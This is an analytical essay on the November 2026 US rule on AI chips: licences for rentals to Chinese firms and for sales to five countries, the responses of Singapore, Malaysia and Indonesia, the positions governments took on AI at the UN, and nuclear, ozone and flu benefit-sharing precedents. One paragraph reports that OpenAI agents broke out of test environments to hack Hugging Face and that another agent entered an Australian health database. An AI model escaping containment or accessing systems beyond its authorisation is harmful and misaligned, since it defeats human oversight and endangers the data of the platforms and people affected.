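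Exporters already needed licences to supply Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. In May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded them that this requirement still applied to any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated. A Chinese company could avoid the requirement by renting data-centre capacity from a Malaysian or Singaporean company.

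The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Officials decide each application case by case. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings.

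The duty still applies after the chips are sold. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent half of them to a firm in Shenzhen, it must first apply to Washington, even if it never dealt with an American seller. The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same danger.

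Data centres already renting above the threshold to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The Bureau also makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster call "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion might well want wording that protects them over past rentals, as the word "henceforth" in Resolution 1540 shielded Pakistan over its past conduct.

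This part of the rule mainly targets China and affects Malaysia indirectly. A data centre in Frankfurt has to turn away the same Chinese customers as one in Johor, so the rule treats both hosts alike. Losing those customers can be a serious commercial loss for a Malaysian operator, particularly one that borrowed money to build for Chinese tenants. But the operator is allowed to keep its chips and rent them to almost anyone else, so it is hard to call this denial of technology to Malaysia.

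The American embargo list includes more than twenty countries, among them Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A Sudanese company therefore could not rent a large cluster in Kenya without an American licence. Few Sudanese companies are likely to want 760 H100s, so the restriction has almost no effect on the country for now, but it will matter more if computing on that scale becomes common.

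### A licence for five countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. This requirement is aimed at the five countries themselves, so their own companies, universities and ministries have to apply, even if they have never had a Chinese customer.

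The rule took effect immediately. The 90 days apply only to existing rentals, and a separate 30-day provision covers certain shipments that were already on their way. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau also warned that it would watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions or a lower standing in the American control system. The United States can therefore punish a government that never agreed to the rule for failing to help enforce it, which in practice makes a national export control close to a binding duty on that government.

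The rule also affects developing countries other than the five that have attracted most of the attention. According to Morrison Foerster, it restores earlier licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:4 has long included Egypt and Pakistan. The United Arab Emirates left that group in July, so a company in Abu Dhabi can apparently buy chips without a licence, while a company in Kuala Lumpur now needs one for the same chips.

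Another change affects countries that hope to design their own chips. A manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and so need a licence, unless the designer can show otherwise. Designers in places that need licences for AI chips have fewer ways to do so. A start-up in Penang designing chips for medical scanners, for example, could face delays that a Californian competitor would not. This restriction is closer to the old complaint about development than the licences for Nvidia's products are, because it affects what a country can learn to make.

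The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the text as an interim final rule, so it took effect first and the public could comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027. The Bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Trade officials from Singapore and Malaysia usually deal with the Bureau, so their contacts there may have had little influence on the text.

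### How good is the case about diversion?

The Bureau chose these five because it considers that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It fears that chips sold to them will end up with companies in China, where the chips could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support espionage and cyberattacks. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures lends some support to this fear in Malaysia's case.

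Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, Tham (2026) reports in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the chips never enter the country, because companies order them through a Singapore office and have them shipped directly elsewhere. This gap is to be expected in a business centre, although buying through an office in one country for delivery to another also makes smuggling easier to hide.

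Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud firm, has raised more suspicion than the statistics have. It made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion, and American investigators want to know whether some of the chips went to China. Malaysia is investigating the firm's local unit. Megaspeed denies the allegations. If they prove true, the case would show that one large buyer got past the existing checks. That would be an argument for licences in Singapore and Malaysia, but not in Brazil. The rule's summary uses the same phrase about diversion for Brazil as for the other countries, and gives no figures for any of them.

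Licences are a reasonable response to smuggling. They let officials check the buyer before the chips ship, and chip smuggling into China is extensive enough to justify some delay for honest customers. They are also much milder than a national quota, since an approved buyer has no fixed limit.

The exemption for American companies is harder to defend on the same ground. The security argument for it is that American officials can demand documents from a company in Seattle and prosecute its managers, which they can't easily do with a company in Johor, and that sellers must still report exempt shipments. But a Japanese company that builds in Malaysia needs a licence, although Japan is a close ally with strict controls of its own. If the risk of leakage were the only consideration, the Bureau could have exempted Japanese buyers too, or any buyer that passed an audit. The exemption is equally consistent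 with a concern for easy enforcement and a wish to favour American cloud companies.

Washington has also relaxed its controls on China itself in return for money, which is some evidence that their stated purpose is a pretext. In January 2026 the Bureau began to consider, case by case, licences to sell some chips there directly. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, the chips must fall below a performance limit and the seller must certify that American customers will not have to wait for theirs. A month earlier, President Trump had announced that the government would take 25% of the proceeds from one such chip, Nvidia's H200.

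The concern about diversion still has some basis. The more powerful chips stayed off limits to China, and officials can check the buyer in a licensed sale but not in a smuggled one. Even so, a Malaysian minister could reasonably ask why an honest company in Penang should wait for permission to buy a chip that the United States is willing to let companies sell in Shanghai. Both sales now need a licence, but that answer is unlikely to satisfy the minister.

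### Compliance, bargaining and a warning from Beijing

Singapore responded within a day. Its ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to American officials and the affected companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would take "clear and firm" action against businesses that used the country to get around them. He offered to help American officials carry out checks, as Singapore had done when they inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. Wong thought the loss of transhipment business was manageable and was more concerned about the chips that Singapore's own companies use.

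In response to the offer, the two governments agreed on 17 November to work on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access", CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports. Singapore depends on its reputation as a safe place to do business, so being suspected would harm it more than helping the inspectors does. A government with a weaker administration, or one more sensitive about foreign officials working in its territory, might find it hard to make the same offer.

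Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the US rules, and that his ministry would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. He said the rules would give investors "clear direction". He was less accommodating about smuggling. He said "We cannot simply accuse", and wanted to see names and shipping documents before acting, because Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that tenants had re-exported chips.

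Malaysia can't prosecute anyone on American suspicion alone, though it may also find the lack of evidence convenient. A buyer refused under the Australia Group's export controls has much the same problem.

By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had told parliament that Malaysia could accept conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other investors from producing chips there for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the American condition as a requirement that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. The Bureau's summary of the rule does not mention this requirement, so he may have been referring to a separate part of the talks or may have misunderstood the rule. He accepted the condition largely because Malaysia needs the investment, saying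 "We have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its semiconductor industry.

In July, before the rule appeared, an Indonesian official accused other countries of weaponising technology chokepoints (Juwita, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, 2026). Indonesia's tone was more practical after the rule, and its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures in response (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). Four days later, the United States said it was ready to cooperate with Indonesia on secure AI exports (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026).

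China warned the United States of retaliation. The threat is awkward for the South-East Asian governments, because they trade heavily with both countries and the American rule requires their companies to turn away Chinese customers. Anwar's distinction between American and other investors looks like an attempt to give each side something.

In these first weeks Singapore and Malaysia did not publicly reject the American concern about smuggling, and both told companies to follow the rules. They had strong reasons to be polite, because they wanted licences and the Bureau had threatened countries that ignored smuggling. Anwar put Malaysia's exports to the United States at 100 billion ringgit. Their restraint is therefore good evidence of how much they need American chips and customers, but it does little to show that they think the rule is fair.

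Negotiating with each country separately also suits Washington, which can offer Singapore or Indonesia terms that it withholds from the others. Anwar seems to have noticed this. On 6 December he said that Malaysia was still negotiating and that tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He had already raised the matter with Wong and hoped to discuss it with Indonesia's president, because a common position among South-East Asian countries would strengthen their case.

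## What governments outside the chip-producing coalition ask for

Governments negotiating over chip licences in November 2026 had reason to choose their words carefully. They had less immediately at stake when they spoke about AI at the United Nations two months earlier. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control.

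The speakers were reacting to real incidents, though nobody had died in them. In July, a swarm of AI agents built by the American company OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The speeches therefore give some indication of how governments talk after such incidents, but reveal little about what they would do after a mass killing.

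In 2003 President Bush asked the UN for a law binding every state, and many non-aligned governments objected. By September 2026 the two sides had nearly swapped positions. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump as telling the Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were going to the UN that same week to ask for oversight. At the Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any "drift toward global governance".

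Developing countries that called for a treaty that week may well have meant it, but the United States had just ruled one out, so they were in little danger of being held to it. Non-aligned governments have been in much the same position since 2001 when demanding inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Seats, access and freedom from control

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects extracts from eleven governments. Two of them, Japan and South Korea, belong to the chip-producing coalition. The table sorts the other nine, along with Brazil and Liberia, by their main request. The selection is too small to show how many governments hold each view, but it shows how widely the views differ.

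| Government | Asks mainly for | Position on control |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A seat | Wants a UN convention, and soon |
| Brazil | A seat | Wants regulation of large technology companies |
| Barbados | A seat | Wants rules that every state could help shape |
| South Africa | A seat | Wants Africa to help write the rules |
| DR Congo | A seat and access | Objects to standards written without developing countries |
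| Liberia | Early safeguards | Wants the Security Council involved |
| Pakistan | A seat and access | Accepts a slower frontier if others may catch up |
| Bangladesh | Access | Stresses technology transfer and skills |
| India | Freedom to build | Wants each nation to choose its own strategy |
| Nigeria | Freedom to build | Rejects a debate led by fear |
| Argentina | No control in advance | Opposes preemptive regulation |

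President Erdoğan of Türkiye made the most explicit request for binding rules, calling a common legal framework long overdue and urging governments to move faster towards a UN convention. Türkiye is not a typical outsider, because it belongs to both the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A convention would let every state take part in the negotiations and then decide whether to join. Negotiating one would probably be slow, since the treaty against nuclear terrorism took about seven years.

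Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados said AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A treaty could meet that standard, but a Security Council decision like Resolution 1540 probably would not. Before the vote on that resolution in 2004, states outside the Council had about four minutes each to comment, and the duty to control exports remained almost unchanged.

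South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have "a stake in shaping the rules". The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She added that they should not simply receive standards they had not properly helped to write.

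None of these three governments rejected controls in principle. They object to who writes the rules, so offering them chips would not resolve their complaint. But they did not say how much influence would be enough, and a government that disliked the final text could always say it had too little.

South Africa and the DR Congo also connected AI with minerals. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, mentioned cobalt, most of which comes from Congolese mines. She also supported a proposed fund for capacity-building (the training, institutions and equipment a country needs to use and regulate AI). South Africa's Lamola wanted more of Africa's minerals processed on the continent. Both governments would probably judge an AI regime partly by what it did for their own industries.

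Liberia was more open to a Security Council role than the history of Resolution 1540 would suggest. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, argued that technologies able to change warfare fell within the Council's mandate, and that governments should set up safeguards before a catastrophe. He said that "Council engagement is not duplication, it is conflict prevention", according to Channel Africa's *AI beyond human control threatens global security, UN warned*. He also warned against regulation heavy enough to prevent useful innovation.

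Brown's "engagement" could mean anything from regular briefings to a binding resolution. Liberia has no frontier AI company that a strict rule would hurt, so it loses little by giving its support. But many low-income countries are in the same position. Liberia and the DR Congo also have votes on the Council until the end of 2027.

### Pakistan's condition

Pakistan accepted more restraint than most. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistani foreign minister Ishaq Dar told the Council that humans must stay in control of the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. He took the calls to slow frontier development seriously but warned that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He said existing divides would get worse if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held back the rest.

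Only some controls would meet this condition. If American and Chinese companies agreed to wait longer before training each new generation of models, the agreement would hold nobody in Pakistan back, because Pakistan has no frontier company to slow down, and it might narrow the gap. A licence requirement for every advanced chip that Pakistan buys would hold the country back and might widen the gap. The American rule of November 2026 restored such a requirement.

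Dar also wanted governments to settle these matters in forums open to every state, although Pakistan was then an elected member of the Security Council. Pakistan was also a member in 2004, when its ambassador said the Council could not legislate for the world and then voted for Resolution 1540. Dar's speech therefore does not show how Pakistan would have voted on a binding text. Pakistan's current term ends on 31 December 2026, so it would not have a vote on any later resolution.

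### Governments that want fewer rules

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. This is a claim to freedom from outside interference, whereas only months earlier India had complained to Washington about losing access to two American models. A global limit on who may train or publish capable models would directly conflict with the right Jaishankar claimed. A requirement that countries license large data centres might not, provided India could write the law itself, as it did under Resolution 1540.

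India does not object to common standards in principle. A year earlier, George, one of its senior diplomats, had told the Security Council that India wanted standards that address risks, promote innovation and keep the benefits accessible to all (*UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, 2025). The right Jaishankar claimed is limited in practice, because India makes no advanced AI chips and has to buy them from companies that the United States can regulate.

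Nigeria's President Tinubu said "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" in a statement read out by his vice-president, Kashim Shettima. He acknowledged that AI could be used in war, but gave more space to health, education and farming. He was objecting to a debate that starts with danger, not to every rule. A limit on the few largest training runs, for instance, would affect almost none of the uses he listed.

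Argentina came closest to refusing control altogether. President Milei said regulation would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and he promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents. He distrusts regulation by any government, including his own, so his complaint was not about technology denial. But he promised only not to regulate "preemptively", which would still allow a law passed after an attack.

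President Lula of Brazil took nearly the opposite view, accusing a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. The two neighbouring countries, both outside the chip-producing coalition, therefore disagreed about whether companies need more control before anyone had raised export licences.

### Collective texts on AI

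Joint texts are milder because many governments have to accept them. The closest to a universal text came from the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 under a General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

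The consultations before the meeting are more revealing than the meeting itself. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drew over 1,500 written submissions and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A government with no frontier company has little influence over how such companies test their models, but it could immediately use money for engineers and computers. The ranking therefore shows what governments most want from the UN, but not whether they would refuse a safety rule.

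The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging on AI's promise for development, on the gaps in computing power and skills, on human rights and the protection of children, and on the need for cooperation. The four areas do not include export licences or binding limits on models or compute. The nearest thing to the old demand is a reference to "access to relevant technologies and resources".

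The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so it records what two diplomats thought most delegations could accept. No government voted for it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that the process's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement harder. The Dialogue is the one AI forum in which Barbados sits as the formal equal of the United States, but it cannot make rules. Its present mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it may not exist in 2028.

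Civil-society groups brought a much angrier text to Geneva. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), written with the Global South Alliance, a partner network, says that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The groups asked governments to invest in publicly owned computing power and to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which all states share a duty but those that are richer and more responsible for the problem do more. In an AI regime, that could mean strict limits for the United States and China and lighter ones for other countries.

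The groups were asking for more control over companies, and they criticised Chinese companies as well as American ones. This sets them apart from the Chinese government, which presents itself as a partner of excluded countries. But the groups do not speak for any state, and governments that hope to attract data centres may not share their hostility to the companies that build them.

Earlier, at a summit in Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77 and China used stronger language than the Geneva summary, rejecting technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. Texts that the United States also supports are milder. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote and with American support. In February 2026 more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at India's summit in New Delhi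 that contained only voluntary measures on access. The United States seems willing to accept almost any wording about helping developing countries, as long as it doesn't entitle them to a particular chip or model.

### The votes on peaceful uses

China's General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses is different because it criticises export restrictions. The Assembly adopted it in 2021 by 78 votes to 53. That was a comfortable majority because the Assembly counts only votes for and against, but the supporters were only two-fifths of the UN's members. About thirty members did not vote. The Assembly adopted later versions in 2022, 2024 and December 2026.

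The opposition came largely from governments that write export-control lists together, and most of the Australia Group voted against the first three versions. The supporters were mostly states outside the supplier groups, although China and Russia belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Many developing countries avoided taking a side.

Concern about AI doesn't seem to have won many more supporters. Twenty more states took part in the November 2026 committee vote on the UN's role in AI governance than in the 2021 vote on peaceful uses, but only one more voted in favour, and abstentions made up most of the difference. The comparison is rough because the two texts dealt with different subjects.

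A vote for China's resolution is weak evidence of how a government would respond to an actual control. The resolution is a recommendation, so supporters take on no obligations and give up no trade. The 2024 text also allows legitimate controls, so a government can vote for it and still support strict licensing.

Kazakhstan's and China's votes would not have helped anyone predict their export policies. Kazakhstan supports the resolution but applies the Australia Group's lists at home, and it joined Pax Silica in June 2026. China has itself required export licences for several rare-earth metals since April 2025.

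These votes do carry some risk, though. The US State Department reports to Congress each year on how often other countries vote with the United States, and a government that wants American chips may prefer to abstain. Some governments that abstained could therefore agree with China's complaint, and some that voted in favour may have done so mainly as a courtesy to Beijing.

Joining an organisation requires slightly more commitment than backing a resolution. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, far fewer than the 78 that backed the peaceful-uses resolution in 2021. Pakistan describes itself as a founding member. Pax Silica gained ten partners in June, including Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan, bringing its total to 24. But a country can join either body without promising to apply or resist any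 control on models or compute.

### Denial or divide?

The Chinese government applies the old wording to AI almost unchanged. At a Security Council debate on 24 November 2026, eight days after the American chip rule appeared, Ambassador Fu Cong defended "the legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes". He also warned against "erecting technological barriers" and stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In September, he told the Council that exclusive technology alliances could restrict progress in smaller countries.

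Among the developing countries that spoke in September, Pakistan came closest to this language. Dar warned that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of "technological exclusion", though that wording comes from paraphrases in Geo News and The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). A year earlier, Pakistan's defence minister told the Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025).

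Other governments talked about a divide. Suminwa and Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, both said in similar terms that the digital divide must not become an AI divide. A country that complains of denial has to name who is refusing it something, but a divide can open without any refusal, for example where a university has no reliable electricity. Ending export licences would answer a complaint of denial, while closing a divide would take money, power lines and teachers. Rahman asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access.

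Several speakers also blamed companies more than states. Lula attacked the race among companies, and Dar objected to decisions by "a handful of companies or capitals". In the older disputes, developing countries complained about governments that refused licences. A country that complains about companies may want more regulation, so not every speech about concentrated power should be counted as opposition to controls.

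The older complaint also had a legal basis that the complaint about AI controls lacks. Under the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties, states renounced weapons and received a written promise of peaceful cooperation, which the Non-Aligned Movement could quote against exporters. No comparable treaty on AI exists, so states have not renounced anything or received such a promise in return. When Fu speaks of the "legitimate rights" of all countries, he can cite the General Assembly's resolutions on peaceful uses, but these are non-binding recommendations.

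For most of the governments that spoke in September, "technology denial" is an analyst's comparison, not their own description. It best fits their complaints about who writes the rules, such as Mottley's demand, which could have come from the 2004 debate on Resolution 1540. Requests for electricity, training or freedom from any regulation fit it poorly.

The speeches also came before the American rule of November, so they cannot show how the five countries on its list would describe their treatment. The Indonesian official's complaint in July about technology chokepoints was close to an accusation of denial, but the government's tone softened once the rule applied to Indonesia. A government waiting for licences has good reason to avoid the word "denial" in public, even if it uses it in private.

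## Access and benefit-sharing in exchange for restraint

At the UN in September 2026, governments that asked for technology, skills and money said little about what they would do in return. Benefit-sharing would turn those requests into a trade, in which a state gets technology, money, services or revenue for taking part in a regime. Governments have tried such trades for nuclear reactors, refrigerants and flu viruses, and several researchers now propose one for AI.

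### What each side would owe

If Kenya joined an AI regime, its parliament might require licences for large data centres. Its officials might report the centres' biggest customers to an international agency and turn away companies that another member had banned. In return, the chip-producing coalition might supply computing time for Kenyan universities and pay for the licensing office.

Kenya has no frontier AI company to slow down, so it would mostly be paid for enforcing the controls. The lowest price it could sensibly accept is the cost of that enforcement plus any business its data centres lose. Whether it could get more depends on how badly the coalition needs its cooperation. Malaysia has ports and data centres, the DR Congo has cobalt and the Gulf states have cheap energy, but many low-income countries have little to withhold except a vote.

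The money could come from aid budgets, a levy on AI companies or a surcharge on chips. Parliaments can cut aid budgets every year, so a levy written into a treaty would be worth more to the recipient than the same sum pledged as aid.

Each side also has to check that the other is complying. The coalition could compare chip sales with what inspectors find in Kenyan data centres. Kenya's task is easier, since it would soon notice if the computers stopped or the money didn't arrive. But Kenya could do less about a default. The coalition could cut off the supply the same day, while Kenya could only stop enforcing the rules, which would hurt the coalition only if somebody dangerous then used a Kenyan data centre.

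### Technical aid from the nuclear agency

The best-known model is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in which he offered to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology under international supervision. The IAEA followed in 1957 and still runs a technical cooperation programme that sends equipment, experts and training to about 150 countries and territories. Much of this work is in medicine, farming and safety rather than power generation, such as providing radiotherapy machines or sterilising insect pests.

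In recent years, the fund behind the programme has had an annual target of €90 million to €100 million. Contributions to it are voluntary, whereas the agency pays for inspections mainly out of compulsory dues. Developing countries have long complained about this and asked for aid that is as predictable as the inspections. Their complaint is fair, because they are obliged to keep their side of the trade while the aid they get in return depends on voluntary funding.

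The International Atomic Energy Agency's aid depends only loosely on a country's nuclear restraint, and withdrawing it does not reliably produce restraint. India, Pakistan and Israel have all received the agency's help without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American auditors complained in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had received a combined total of more than $55 million from 1997 to 2007. After Iran defied the Security Council over enrichment, the agency's board suspended 22 of Iran's 55 aid projects in 2007, but Iran continued enriching. The projects were worth only a few million dollars and were unlikely to matter more to Iran than its national nuclear programme.

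### Does peaceful nuclear aid spread weapons?

A provider of assistance also has to consider whether its help increases the danger. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

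Civilian nuclear agreements are a rough measure of aid, since one may lead to a reactor and another to little more than an exchange of visits. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government already considering a bomb has good reason to sign such agreements, and researchers can control for its enemies more easily than for its private intentions.

Four scholars replied to the article, and the same journal published the exchange, including his answer, as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010). Kroenig's book, *Exporting the Bomb*, found a link between weapons and a narrower category, sensitive nuclear assistance. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) studied the IAEA's programme and found that recipients of aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. Such aid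 is a much smaller part of the programme than the radiotherapy machines.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) provides the main evidence on the other side. Miller compared states that had or were building nuclear power programmes with states that did not. The first group was not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Among states that did pursue them, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

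Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Foreign purchases, reactors and inspections give intelligence agencies more to watch, so a secret weapons effort is more likely to be discovered. The government also has more to lose from sanctions. He credits this restraint largely to governments that worried about the spread of reactors and built the controls, so his result doesn't imply that suppliers could have been less careful.

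The two findings are compatible because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted power programmes. A country might gain skills from foreign training without building a power station, and would then have the capability without the reliance on foreign fuel that encourages restraint.

Only about twenty countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, which limits what either study can prove. In an average year, the chance that a given country would start was roughly 0.3%. If aid doubled that chance, the yearly risk would still look negligible, but the risk over thirty years would rise from about 9% to about 17%. These numbers are illustrative, not Fuhrmann's estimates. With so few cases, a study could easily miss a real effect of that size, so Miller's failure to find a significant difference is weaker evidence than it sounds.

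For AI, the nuclear studies support offering help that the recipient needs to keep receiving over one-time help that it can keep regardless of what it does next. They are a poor guide to the level of risk, however. A country needs years to turn a reactor into a weapon, which gives inspectors time to act, whereas a criminal who obtains a dangerous model can misuse it within hours.

### Ninety tonnes in Kazakhstan

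The IAEA's fuel bank was meant to remove countries' fear of being cut off from supplies of reactor fuel. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments put up another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway did so. The agency now stores 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan, about enough for the first fuel load of one large reactor.

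A country can buy from the reserve if a supplier has cut it off for reasons that are not commercial or technical and it can't get fuel elsewhere. It must have accepted inspections of all its nuclear facilities, and the agency must have found no diversion and have no open safeguards issue with it. It pays the market price in advance. The uranium must still go to a manufacturer that can make fuel rods for the country's reactor, and there may be only one or two that can.

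Developing countries on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board held up the plan for a nuclear fuel bank in 2009. Many were wary of guaranteed fuel, as the Non-Aligned Movement still was in 2026, particularly because other proposals at the time were aimed at buyers who would give up enrichment. The board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six members abstaining, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. All three had enriched uranium at some point, so they had more reason than most to protect the right to do it.

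The bank's rules do not require a buyer to give up that right. This concession made the bank acceptable but removed most of its value as a trade, because members get insurance without accepting any new restraint. The sceptics were also right that the insurance is limited. It covers a dispute with one supplier but not a dispute with the agency, and one reactor load would cover little of the shortfall if several countries lost their supply at once.

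### The price of Indian and Chinese membership

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 came much closer to a real exchange of benefits for restraint. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts for ten years. India and China, which expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people, thought the delay was inadequate and stayed out.

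India and China could wait to join the Montreal Protocol because they had more than a third of the world's population. If they had built their refrigerators around CFCs, they would have cancelled out much of what other countries were giving up. At London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund that pays the "agreed incremental costs" of switching, meaning the expenses a factory would not otherwise have had. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, and would rise to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

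The sums later grew. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to stop producing CFCs. The parties set its budget for 2024 to 2026 at $965 million.

Three features made the promise believable. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's executive committee, and decisions need a majority of each group, so the donors cannot run it alone. Donors pay according to an agreed scale. The London amendments also state that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology arriving. A developing country that doesn't get them can notify the treaty's secretariat and lawfully slow down, because nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it while the parties consider what to do.

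The protocol also discouraged refusal by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. It is hard to tell how much India and China were swayed by the money and how much by the threat of losing export markets. The money probably mattered a good deal, since both governments had specifically asked for it and joined soon after it was promised.

Two advantages of the Montreal Protocol would be hard to reproduce in an AI agreement. Chemical companies had found substitutes for CFCs, so countries could stop using them without giving up refrigeration. Scientists can also detect violations by measuring CFCs in the air, but they cannot detect an unlicensed AI training run this way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. A year later others traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

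The United States accepted the fund only with wording stating that it set no precedent for other environmental problems. The American government evidently expected developing countries to ask for the same terms again.

### Indonesia withholds its flu samples

Indonesia had samples of H5N1 bird flu that other countries urgently wanted. Since 1952 national laboratories had sent flu viruses free to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which used them to track mutations and choose strains for vaccines. By 2007 H5N1 was killing more people in Indonesia than in any other country, and by the end of that year more than ninety had died there. When the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, she stopped sending samples. She argued that Indonesia was supplying the virus free but would be unable to afford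 the vaccine.

This was a dangerous way to bargain because it left Indonesians and other countries with less warning of a pandemic. But her complaint about supply was sound. In the 2009 flu pandemic, rich countries had already bought most of the vaccine that companies could make. The WHO eventually delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst had passed.

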